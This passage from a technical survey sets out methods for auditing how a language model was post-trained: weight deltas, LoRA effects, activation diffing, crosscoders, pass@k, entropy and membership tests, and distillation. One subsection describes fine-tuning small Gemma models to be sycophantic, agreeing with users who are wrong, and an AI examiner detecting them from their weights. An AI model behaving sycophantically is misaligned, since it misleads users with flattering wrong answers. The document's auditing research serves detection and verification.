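A fair comparison would also use the same learning rate throughout, and these studies do not establish that they did. Yu and colleagues trained their SFT models at a learning rate of 1e-5, ten times the rate they used for on-policy distillation, and took DeepScaleR and JustRL from other developers. Zhu and colleagues also relied mainly on published checkpoints. Chen, Shang and Liu came closest to a fair comparison, using the same base model, the same data and what they call "aligned optimization processes". The experiment proposed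 earlier, with RLVR and two kinds of SFT at matched learning rates, could also settle this if researchers compared the deltas at equal lengths. Until then, low drift and small rotation are mainly evidence that training changed the model little.

### What LoRA does to these measures

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W. If B has 32 columns, the change BA has rank 32 at most, whether the developer used SFT or RL. After the developer merges BA into W and rounds the result to bf16, the change in W will usually have full numerical rank. Its singular values should still drop sharply after the 32nd, unless the changes were so small that rounding erased most of them.

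Within that limit, the weight changes from RL with LoRA can be very concentrated. Chen, Qian and colleagues found that the leading component dominated more during RL with LoRA than during RL with full training. They divide σ₁ by the sum of the singular values, without squaring. For the delta with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, their measure gives 9%, while the energy share is 50%, so their figures are not comparable with energy shares.

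*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that the weight changes from the RL stage of a chess model trained with LoRA had an average effective rank of 2.5 out of a possible 32. In one feed-forward matrix, 89% of the change's energy was in a single direction. Feed-forward matrices held 86% of the energy of the whole change, and attention matrices held the rest. These results come from a single run with no comparable SFT run, so they do not show that RL caused the concentration.

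A LoRA delta also can't substitute for a full one. Ye and colleagues trained rank-one adapters with GRPO and compared them with the leading component of the weight change from full RL training. The overall cosine similarity was close to zero. The output directions agreed better than the input directions, but an examiner searching for a known RL direction by cosine similarity would have missed the match.

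Zhu and colleagues also tested their theory by comparing LoRA with PiSSA, a variant whose thin matrices start from the principal directions of W, in RL runs of 200 steps. PiSSA brought no clear gain at any of three ranks, and it often collapsed at the higher learning rates, where ordinary LoRA was more stable. This fits the claim that RL works poorly along principal directions. However, PiSSA's matrices start with large entries, so the same learning rate changes the model more, which could also explain the collapses.

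Before interpreting a low stable rank, the examiner should check for LoRA. Unchanged embeddings and normalisation layers suggest LoRA, and a sharp drop in the singular values after the 16th, 32nd or 64th is stronger evidence. If both are present, the low rank probably reflects the adapter's size, and the examiner should not count it as evidence of RL.

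## Comparing internal activations before and after training

The weight measurements so far depend heavily on the learning rate, the rounding and the use of LoRA. Another approach, called model diffing, is to run the reference checkpoint and the examined one on the same text and compare their activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer outputs for each token and the next layer takes as input. The version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights has 36 layers, and each activation has 2,048 numbers. The examiner chooses a layer and subtracts one checkpoint's activations from the other's. If the developer has reordered or rotated the embedding dimensions, the examiner has to undo that first, because it reorders or rotates the activations in the same way.

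The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything to a human reader, so the examiner also needs a way to interpret the differences.

### What the average difference reveals

The simplest way to summarize the differences in activations is to average them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through models from before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the differences between the middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret an average, they inserted it into the model during a neutral prompt and noted which words the model predicted next. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary", although the web text had nothing to do with cakes. They also added the average to the model's activations while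 it answered unrelated questions, and the answers became more like the training text.

An AI agent received these words and answers and could send five more prompts to both models. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method does not require the fine-tuned model's immediate parent, since it worked about as well when the reference was the base model from before chat training.

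Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example has the same subject, a model can lower its loss by favouring that subject even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. With equal amounts of ordinary and single-subject text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

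All 33 models had learned from example text, so these results do not show whether the method can recognise RL. An examiner could still use it to check a developer's description of the training data. If the developer says the data was general conversation but the average difference produces words about stock trading, the examiner has reason to ask the developer to explain the mismatch.

### An AI examiner that reads weights

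An AI examiner can work from the weights alone, as in the search for a poisoned model. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could use this method to find a sycophantic model, one that agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, on quiz questions in which the user suggests an answer. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly, and the other learned to repeat the suggestion. Claude received the weights of both and could analyse them in Python, but could not run either model.

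Claude picked the sycophantic model in all six attempts, two for each of three pairs. The two attempts on each pair gave nearly the same answer, so a fairer count is three out of three, which would happen by chance one time in eight. In the earlier study that Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra failed in all four attempts.

Claude also had the models' vocabulary and embedding matrix, which let it compute how strongly each attention head copies answer labels such as "A" or "4". It reasoned that a sycophantic model has to copy the user's letter. The heads it named failed Kundu's check, but that check measured how strongly each head attended to the user's suggestion, so it could not confirm or refute a claim about copying. When Claude also had attention patterns on prompts it had written, it was again right six times out of six, and every head it named passed.

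Claude did much worse at identifying a model's training data. Kundu gave it the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts. Network size also matters when the AI has no tools. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra could reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse with 3,457.

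Kundu's test was also easier than an examiner's task. Claude was told that exactly one model in each pair was sycophantic, and the two models differed only in the answers they had learned to give. A comparable test for RL would use pairs of models with the same skill, one trained with RL and the other with SFT.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

An average shows only a shift that is present most of the time. To find changes that appear on only some texts, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Its encoder chooses the features and their strengths, and its decoder adds them up to rebuild the activation. One public autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B has 32,768 features and uses 50 at a time. Because so few are active at once, many of them respond to something recognisable, such as whitespace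 and markup.

A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. It describes both models' activations on a token with one shared set of features, but each feature has a separate output vector for each model. Training penalises the length of these vectors, so a feature that does not help to rebuild the base model's activations ends up with almost no vector there. The examiner can then score each feature by

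‖v(tuned)‖ / ( ‖v(base)‖ + ‖v(tuned)‖ ),

where v is the feature's output vector for a model and ‖·‖ here adds up the absolute values of its entries. A score of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally. A score near 1 means that it belongs to the tuned model alone, and a score near 0 that training has removed it. Sizes of 1 in the base model and 3 in the tuned one give 0.75.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare SFT with RL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with SFT on worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. Most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training. After SFT, many features scored above 0.8, some close to 1, and others scored close to 0, whereas very few were near either end after RL. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed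 the same pattern.

The features also developed differently over time. Shi and colleagues took the 50 features most specific to the tuned model at each of five points in training. The lists overlapped heavily from early on in SFT, but in RL consecutive lists had almost nothing in common until near the end. An examiner with intermediate checkpoints could look for this difference.

Like most of the weight studies, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. The learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL (5 × 10⁻⁵ versus 1 × 10⁻⁶), and larger weight changes would probably create more new features whatever the method. The SFT text also came from another model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the text. Half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which resembles the SFT data and may have made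 SFT features easier to find.

Shi and colleagues also looked for features that explain why RL on mathematics improved answers to other questions. They selected questions that only the RL model answered correctly, not the base model, then identified features that were consistently more active in the RL model. Switching these features off made the RL models fail on 14 to 46% of the selected questions. Strengthening them made the base models succeed on 13 to 56%.

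These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because how the questions were selected guarantees the direction of the result. The RL model starts with every question right and the base model with every question wrong, so any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. Even guessing among four options would get a quarter of the questions right.

### A feature for calling tools

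*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) is the crosscoder study most relevant to whether RL was agentic. It compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained with RL to call tools. Most of the study's 48 crosscoders reserved 3 to 10% of the features for each model and shared the rest between the two.

Strengthening a single feature reserved for the RL model raised the share of prompts on which that model called a correct tool by 65 percentage points, although this result comes from the best setting on only 40 prompts. The features that best separated tool prompts from ordinary text respond to the formatting around tool calls, such as the markers that open them. Some of the skill was in the features shared by both models, since the base model's score rose from 0% to 6.8% on average when the researchers passed its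 activations through the crosscoders.

An examiner who found such a feature would have good evidence that the training involved tool calls, but not that it was RL. The crosscoder reserves features for the tuned model by design, so it would probably learn some for an SFT model too. Shportko and colleagues studied one pair of models and had no SFT model for comparison. They also trained the crosscoders partly on the tool-use prompts from the RL run, whereas an examiner would have to guess the task.

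### How far apart two runs of the same recipe are

Training a model twice with the same recipe produces two different models, because the data order and random starting values change. A difference between a base model and one trained model means little until the examiner knows how large this variation is. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the Trace score, measured this variation in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*.

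They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call functions, using SFT, DPO and GRPO, and repeated each recipe with different random seeds. To compare two checkpoints, they did the following:

1. They ran each checkpoint on 500 passages of general text and recorded which features were active at the last token, in layer 14 and in layer 22. The same autoencoders, trained on the base model, served every checkpoint.
2. For each pair of features, one from each layer, they multiplied the two strengths and averaged the result over the passages.
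3. They kept the 10,000 strongest pairs as the links of a graph.
4. They computed the distance between two graphs as

D = 1 − (links in both graphs) / (links in at least one).

If training replaces 300 of the 10,000 links, 9,700 links are in both graphs and 10,300 are in at least one, so D is 0.058. A trained model stands out if it is further from the base than any two reruns are from each other.

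| Training | Distance from base | Distance between reruns | Runs that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA, 29 steps | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT of all weights, 29 steps | 0.308–0.319 | 0.095–0.126 | 4 of 4 |
| SFT with LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.044–0.045 | 0.022–0.026 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO with LoRA, 12 steps | 0.032–0.034 | 0.030–0.033 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO with LoRA, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 | 1 of 4 |
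| DPO with LoRA, 60 steps | 0.032–0.037 | 0.029–0.033 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO of all weights, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT with LoRA replaced about 300 links, while two reruns of it differed from each other by about 185. The SFT change is clearly larger than the variation between reruns, but that variation is more than half its size. DPO is borderline, and none of the five GRPO runs stands out from the variation.

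The GRPO runs were light but had an effect. In the run that Chen and colleagues tested, accuracy on 100 new function-calling problems rose from 53% to about 89%. SFT reached 64%, but with so few problems, that improvement could be due to chance.

Random directions separated SFT from the GRPO runs as well as the autoencoder features did. So did simpler measures of the activations, including CKA, the similarity measure used in the AWM lineage test. An examiner can therefore compare activations this way even when nobody has published an autoencoder for the model.

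However, this may depend on the data. The 900 SFT examples were all about function calling, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the shift may be the kind of bias that Minder and colleagues found after narrow training. If so, SFT on more varied data would be harder to detect.

### Why four reruns cannot give a small p-value

The distance from the base to one SFT model was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. But Chen and colleagues prove that with four reruns, the p-value cannot be below 0.2, however large the distance.

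The null hypothesis is that training changes the graph no more than rerunning the recipe does, so the base model and k reruns form a set of k + 1 interchangeable checkpoints. A checkpoint is the odd one out if it is further from each of the others than any two of the others are from each other.

There can be only one. Suppose A and C were both the odd one out, and take any third checkpoint G. Since A is the odd one out, A is further from G than C is. Since C is too, C is further from G than A is, which is a contradiction. All k + 1 checkpoints are equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that it is the base model is at most

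p = 1 / (k + 1).

With k = 4 reruns, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5. The six pairwise distances between those reruns do not lower this limit, because they all come from the same four runs. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT models, and all of them stood out, which gives p ≤ 1/21, or about 0.048.

The null hypothesis is somewhat artificial because every run starts from the base model, so the base model is not interchangeable with the runs. An examiner can avoid this problem by testing the developer's declared recipe. If the declaration is true, the examined checkpoint and the examiner's own reruns come from the same recipe and are interchangeable. With 19 reruns on matching hardware and software, the examiner would have evidence against the declaration at the 5% level if the examined checkpoint were the most different of the 20 models. This test requires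 the developer's data and settings, and it is affordable only when the training was short.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT models were further from the base model than all four DPO models. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight models are furthest away, and two of them separate the recipes perfectly. If the recipes had the same effect, the probability of perfect separation would therefore be 2/70, or about 0.03. But the SFT learning rate was ten times the DPO rate, so the difference between the recipes can't be attributed to the training method alone.

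### A supposed sign of RL that was already in the base

Chen and colleagues also show that an examiner with only the final model could mistake a property of the base model for an effect of RL. In the graph of one GRPO model, the top 1% of active features in layer 22 received 42.9% of the total link strength. In the base model, the top 1% received 42.7%, and nearly all of the dominant features were the same. Shuffling the strengths among the links of the base model's graph gives only about 33%, so someone who looked at the GRPO model alone might conclude that RL had concentrated its activity in a few features.

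The hardware can also affect the result. Building the same checkpoint's graph on a different type of GPU changed the result by 0.030 to 0.037, about as much as retraining the model. Chen and colleagues at first reported that DPO became easier to detect with more training steps, but withdrew the claim after finding that they had built the base model's graph on one type of GPU and most of the DPO graphs on another. An examiner should therefore process both checkpoints on the same type of GPU, and process one of them twice to check that the result is stable.

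### What a shift or a null result supports

Comparing activations is good at detecting SFT, especially on narrow data, and at identifying what that data was about. The evidence that it detects RL is much weaker. It would have missed all of the GRPO runs that greatly improved function calling, so a null result is no reason to believe a developer who says a model was not trained with RL.

A null result does not show that the change was random. Suppose every GRPO run replaced the same 90 links and another 95 of its own. Each run would then differ from the base by 185 links and from any other run by 190, which is close to what Chen and colleagues measured. No run would stand out, even though about half of the change would be the same in every run. The result also depends on the text used. RL on function calling may change activations mainly on function-calling prompts, and the test used general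 text. When Chen and colleagues switched to function-calling prompts, the runs varied so much that even SFT no longer stood out. They also did not test long RL runs on mathematics, which might leave a larger shift.

A large shift, however, does not rule out RL, because earlier SFT can account for most of it. In Tulu 3, the SFT stage moved the graph by 0.33 and the DPO stage by 0.20. Two alternative RL stages that followed moved it by only 0.04 and 0.09. Comparing the final model with the base would therefore mostly show the effects of SFT and DPO.

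For the mathematics model in the opening example, activations close to those of R1-Qwen would be consistent with RLVR or DPO, and probably also with SFT at a low learning rate. A large shift would support the developer's account that SFT took place, but would not show whether RL followed it.

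## Testing behaviour for signs of reinforcement learning

Behaviour can change a great deal even when internal measurements barely change. The GRPO runs that hardly moved a model's activations still made it much better at calling functions. To look for changes in behaviour, the examiner gives the reference checkpoint and the examined one the same prompts and compares their answers. Signs of RL may include less varied answers or greater skill at long tasks that require tools.

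### One attempt and many attempts

The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and pass@k is the average of this over all problems in the test.

Suppose a test has ten problems. The reference checkpoint solves each of them on 10% of attempts. The examined checkpoint solves seven of them on 80% of attempts and never solves the other three.

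| Attempts | Reference checkpoint | Examined checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 56% |
| 8 | 57% | 70% |
| 32 | 97% | 70% |

The examined checkpoint scores far higher than the reference with one attempt per problem, but the reference overtakes it at twelve attempts because the reference has some chance of solving each of the ten problems.

Yue and colleagues argued that RL has this effect in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared base models with their RLVR versions across several model families, sizes and algorithms. They concluded that the base models already contained all the reasoning paths of the RLVR models, and could solve some problems that the RLVR models no longer could.

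Later work found exceptions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher solve rates with both one attempt and 256 attempts per problem for models trained from Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The method finds problems at the edge of what the model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies RL. The new solutions may have come from the teacher, so these gains do not show that RL alone widened the range of problems the models could solve.

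Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, report scores for SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, before and after GRPO training on mathematics problems. They also tested the base model without further training, fixing the first few tokens of its answer in advance. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME 2024 has 30 harder ones.

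| Model | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 16 attempts | AIME 2024, 1 attempt | AIME 2024, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 19.3% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 5.9% |
| Base with a fixed opening | 50.6% | 82.1% | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| After GRPO | 62.7% | 87.3% | 3.5% | 23.6% |

On MATH-500, the gain from GRPO shrinks from 43 points at one attempt to 18 at sixteen, but on AIME 2024 it grows from 3 points to 18, so whether the gain shrinks or grows depends on how hard the problems are. Sixteen attempts are also too few to show whether the base model would catch up at 256. The fixed opening also produces a shrinking gain on MATH-500, from 31 points to 13. Anything that makes a model's good answers more frequent should have this effect, whether or not RL was involved.

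An examiner who uses large values of k should also read some of the successful answers, because a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a short numerical answer by luck.

### Entropy and repeated phrasing

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Two tokens at 50% each give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 95% and 5% gives 0.20. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, describe how RL leaves many tokens of an answer with almost no entropy. This happens even on problems that were not in the training data, which helps an examiner who does not know what those problems were.

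Whole answers also become more alike during reinforcement learning. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained a Qwen2.5 base model with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that encourages exploration. They sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training problems at several points in training. Under both algorithms, the answers became steadily less diverse in wording, logic and meaning, and for most problems they settled into two to four patterns of reasoning.

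They also counted three-word fragments of symbolic reasoning that recurred in at least half of the answers to a problem. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on unseen ones.

These measurements come from RL runs with no matching SFT run for comparison. SFT also concentrates probability, in its case on the tokens of the example answers, so examples written in a uniform style could plausibly make a model's answers just as repetitive. The examiner can test this by running SFT from the same reference checkpoint on the kind of data the developer declares and measuring how much diversity it removes. The examiner needs to sample both checkpoints at the same temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

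### Swapping the openings of answers

Wang and colleagues traced much of RL's effect to the first few tokens of an answer. They had either the base model Olmo-3-7B or a version trained directly from it with RL begin each answer, and the other model finish it. The first model wrote through the first blank line and the two tokens after it. They did this four times for each MATH-500 problem.

| Model that writes the opening | Model that continues | Correct answers |
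|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | RL | 43.7% |
| RL | RL | 75.1% |
| RL | Base | 77.7% |

The base model did as well as the RL model when it continued an opening written by the RL model, but the RL model did barely better than the base model when it had to continue the base model's opening. In 99% of the RL model's answers, "Okay" followed the first blank line. In a GRPO run on the same base model, the probability of starting with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same preceding text, the base and RL models assigned similar probabilities to tokens after the first two.

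One part of the result may be exaggerated, because the base model sometimes writes a short final answer straight away. The opening it writes can then contain a wrong answer before the RL model takes over.

An examiner can run this swap without training anything. If the reference checkpoint matches the examined one when given its openings, then training mainly changed how answers begin. Methods other than RL can also make that change. Wang and colleagues edited a single weight matrix in the base model so that it produced the opening about 95% of the time, and the model became nearly as accurate as when the opening was fixed in advance. SFT on answers that begin with "Okay" could presumably do the same, since the opening works at least partly because of reasoning examples the developers included in the base model's training.

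The swap can also fail to detect RL. No opening that Wang and colleagues tried helped Llama-3.1-8B much, and the best ones raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by only two to three points. Their RL models had no SFT stage before RL, so a model with several stages of post-training may behave differently.

### Token-level probability differences

Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magnitude*, compare the two models at every token of an answer. For each token they compute

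Δ log p = log p(RL) − log p(base),

where both probabilities are conditional on the same preceding text. For the "Okay" opening above, the total difference is log(0.65/0.14), or about 1.5. A positive value means that training made the token more likely.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a fuller account of the same work, tested whether such measures could distinguish text written by the RL model from text written by the base model. Most tokens had values near zero. Entropy and KL divergence, which ignore the direction of a change, had nearly the same distribution on both kinds of text. The signed difference had a long positive tail on the RL model's text and a long negative tail on the base model's text.

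That separation is less informative than it looks. A model's log-probability minus another model's, averaged over text the first model wrote, is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Almost any pair of different models, including a base model and its SFT version, would therefore show two tails pointing in opposite directions.

The replacement experiment is more useful. The base model wrote an answer one token at a time, and the RL model replaced any token whose Δ log p fell below a threshold with its own choice. Replacing about 10% of the tokens raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 to the RL model's level. Choosing the positions by KL divergence required more replacements, and choosing them by entropy required more still.

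The proposed explanation is that a token's contribution to the RL gradient is proportional to 1 − p, so training acts most on low-probability tokens. The SFT gradient contains the same factor, as in the earlier example of tokens at 95% and 5%. An examiner would therefore need to know the replacement share for comparable SFT models before treating a low share as a sign of RL, and these experiments used only RLVR models.

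### RL with random rewards as a probe

The reference checkpoint may have been able to achieve some of a model's gain easily. One way to test this is to train the reference with RL that assigns each reward by coin toss. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Any improvement must therefore come from what the checkpoint already contains and from the wording of the prompts.

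Mao and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, using synthetic arithmetic problems and 500 training steps. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than about half a percentage point on average. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points, but random rewards added only 4.3. Shortly after mid-training began, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, from a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

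The average gain of 26.8 points at that last checkpoint came from four of the eight random-reward runs, which reached 59 to 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. An examiner would need many runs to learn anything from this probe.

The instruction in the prompt also mattered. In a related experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% without it.

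If training the reference checkpoint with random rewards brings it close to the examined checkpoint's score, the examined checkpoint's gain is weak evidence that its training taught it which answers were correct. The probe can't be used to determine when earlier training happened or what kind it was. The early pretraining checkpoints responded little, so a small response could mean that a checkpoint has already had RL or that it is early in pretraining. Mao and colleagues left out post-trained checkpoints because earlier post-training would have made the results hard to interpret.

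### Testing whether particular problems were used in RL

An examiner may suspect that a developer trained on a known set of problems. Researchers usually score tests for this by their AUC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen training problem above a randomly chosen unseen one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

The traditional test checks whether the model gives an unusually high probability to the published solution. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compared how well this works after SFT and after RLVR. It trained Qwen2-7B on 64 problems from MATH-500 and held out another 64, using the same split for both methods. The AUC was 0.908 after two passes of SFT on the solutions. It was 0.494 after RLVR, because the reward depended on the final answer, not on the published solution.

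RLVR still changed the model's accuracy. The share of correct attempts rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the training problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the held-out ones.

This contrast is one of the few behavioural results that bear directly on whether a model was trained with SFT or RL. SFT on published solutions should make those solutions much more probable relative to similar unseen ones. If a developer says it used SFT in this way, but the model is more accurate on the training problems without that rise in probability, the claim is doubtful. However, SFT on differently worded solutions could produce the same pattern, and the accuracy gap in this experiment was only just distinguishable from zero.

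Several newer tests look for traces that do not depend on a published solution:

- Self-Critique, from Tao and colleagues, asks the model to solve a problem and then to solve it in a different way. It compares the entropy of the two answers token by token. Similar curves suggest that the model has settled on one path.
- Min-kNN Distance, from Zhang and colleagues, samples many answers and finds the edit distance from each one to its closest neighbour. It then averages the k smallest distances. If four answers have nearest-neighbour distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 and k is 2, the score is 0.1. Low scores suggest a training problem.
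- DIBA, from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, measures how accuracy and token probabilities changed from the checkpoint before RL. A small classifier, trained on problems whose status is known, combines these measurements.
- LaRA, from Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, removes key information from a problem and measures how the activations shift in each layer, compared with similar problems.

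| Test | Needs the earlier checkpoint? | AUC in its own paper |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | No | 0.70 and 0.64, averages for two models |
| Min-kNN Distance | No | 0.70, average over eight models |
| DIBA | Yes | 0.71–0.84 |
| LaRA | No | 0.54–0.80 |

None of these is reliable for a single problem. Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.51 for Self-Critique on their eight models. LaRA was tested on 30 training problems and 30 others per model, so an AUC below about 0.65 could easily be chance, and two of its three results are below that.

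Differences between the problem sets may partly explain some of the Min-kNN results. For four published models, the training problems and the unseen ones came from different sources, and even ordinary perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model, scored an average of 0.67 at telling them apart. On the four models with controlled problem sets, perplexity averaged 0.53 while Min-kNN Distance still averaged 0.68, which is better evidence that Min-kNN Distance detects training.

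DIBA works best on problems where training made a difference. For problems the model always solved both before and after RL, its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55. Liu and colleagues also got an AUC of about 0.7 on a tool-use dataset, so the approach may extend to agentic training. But they assume the examiner already knows RL took place. A positive result shows that a problem probably influenced training, but SFT on the same problem might also produce one.

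### Comparing agentic skill fairly

A base model can fail at agentic tasks for reasons that have little to do with skill, such as writing a tool call in the wrong format or stopping after one answer. The prompt alone can make a large difference. Wang and colleagues tested an RL-trained version of Olmo-3-32B that answered correctly in 89.7% of MATH-500 attempts with its training prompt but in 54.3% with another simple prompt.

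A fair comparison could follow these steps:

1. Choose tasks that neither checkpoint is likely to have trained on, with a program that checks the final state of the environment.
2. Use the same scaffold for both checkpoints, meaning the program that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Keep the tools and their descriptions the same.
3. Try several prompts on separate practice tasks, including prompts with worked examples of tool calls, and give each checkpoint the one that suits it best. Report results with a common prompt as well.
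4. Set the same limits on tokens, tool calls and time.
5. Repeat every task several times and report pass@1 and pass@k.
6. Count badly formatted calls separately from poor decisions.

To test recovery from errors, the examiner can save a task's history just after a tool fails and let both checkpoints continue from there. Otherwise each checkpoint faces only the errors it caused, and a more careful one may face hardly any. The examiner could also adapt the opening swap by letting the reference continue after the examined checkpoint's first few actions. If the reference then succeeds about as often as the examined checkpoint, much of the difference between them comes from those first actions.

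Persistence is harder to isolate because small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. If a model completes each step correctly with probability 0.95 and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes 77% of five-step tasks and 36% of twenty-step tasks. At 0.99 per step, it finishes 95% and 82%. The improvement is 18 points on the short tasks and 46 on the long ones, even though only per-step reliability has changed. An examiner should estimate reliability on short tasks, use it to predict results on long ones, and check whether the model exceeds the prediction. If it does, that would suggest that it notices and repairs its mistakes.

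SFT and RL can produce quite different levels of skill from the same base model. In the function-calling experiments of Chen, Le and colleagues, GRPO reached about 89% and SFT 64%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but SFT ran for far fewer steps, so more SFT might have narrowed it. The experiments also tested function calls rather than long tasks. A comparable experiment for agents would train both versions in the same environments with similar amounts of computation, then test them on unfamiliar tools, failed calls and tasks of increasing length. Unfamiliar tools matter because, as Tao and colleagues note, earlier research often found that RL generalises better than SFT.

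A large gain under the fair protocol is good evidence that the examined checkpoint is a more capable agent than the reference, but poor evidence that it was trained with agentic RL. A model can also learn from records of a stronger agent's actions, and TCOD-B2F learned its household tasks by on-policy distillation. If a developer says that an agent learned by imitation, they should be able to show the examiner the records it imitated. For a rule aimed at dangerous long-term planning, the agent's capability may matter more than how the developer produced it.

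## Telling reinforcement learning apart from distillation

A model can acquire an RL-trained agent's skills by imitating it, so having those skills doesn't prove that the model itself received RL updates. Offline distillation, in which the teacher writes the training text, usually changes the weights much more than RL does. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, changes the weights almost exactly as RL does, and several developers now use it late in post-training.

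### Offline distillation

The distillation that produced R1-Qwen left 3% of the weights unchanged and had a delta of about 12%. The RL that turned R1-Qwen into DeepScaleR left 78% unchanged and had a delta of 0.07%. Much of that gap is due to the scale of the distillation, which DeepSeek ran on about 800,000 samples. Yu and colleagues trained two SFT models from R1-Qwen with much lighter distillation, using at most one teacher answer for each of about 17,000 problems. Those models had deltas below 1%, not far from JustRL's 0.50%. A lower learning rate for distillation would narrow the gap further. A delta of several percent is therefore strong evidence of heavier training than these RL runs, such as large-scale distillation or continued pretraining, although RL may still have followed. A delta between 0.1% and 1% could come from either RL or distillation.

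Distillation also appears to change a model's activations more than RL does. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with models trained from them, using short safe and unsafe prompts. The average cosine similarity to the base model's activations was 0.79 to 0.96 for DeepSeek's distilled versions and at least 0.9998 for versions trained with RL alone.

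Tsatsos treats the RL figures as preliminary and left those models out of the main study. The records of that run are incomplete, and for one base model they do not show which of three RL checkpoints Tsatsos used. All the RL checkpoints came from a single project, SimpleRL-Zoo, and Tsatsos says these checkpoints show nothing about RL in general.

The main study also suggests that a large shift in activations doesn't prove there was no RL. For each model, Tsatsos subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average on unsafe ones and measured how far training had rotated the resulting direction. Distillation rotated it by 31 to 35 degrees. The training for Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which included both SFT and RL from human feedback, rotated it by 24 degrees.

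### On-policy distillation

Yu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of checkpoints from before and after training. Seven pairs involved on-policy distillation, three involved RLVR, and three involved SFT on another model's answers. The table leaves out the SFT pairs.

| Starting model | Training | Size of delta | Weights unchanged | Stable rank | Overlap with principal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
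| R1-Qwen | RL (DeepScaleR) | 0.07% | 77.9% | 16.1 | 5.3% |
| R1-Qwen | Distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.05% | 83.0% | 9.2 | 5.0% |
| R1-Qwen | RL (JustRL) | 0.50% | 34.7% | 12.4 | 8.4% |
| R1-Qwen | Distillation from JustRL | 0.12% | 69.8% | 7.1 | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | RL | 0.04% | 88.0% | 17.3 | 4.7% |
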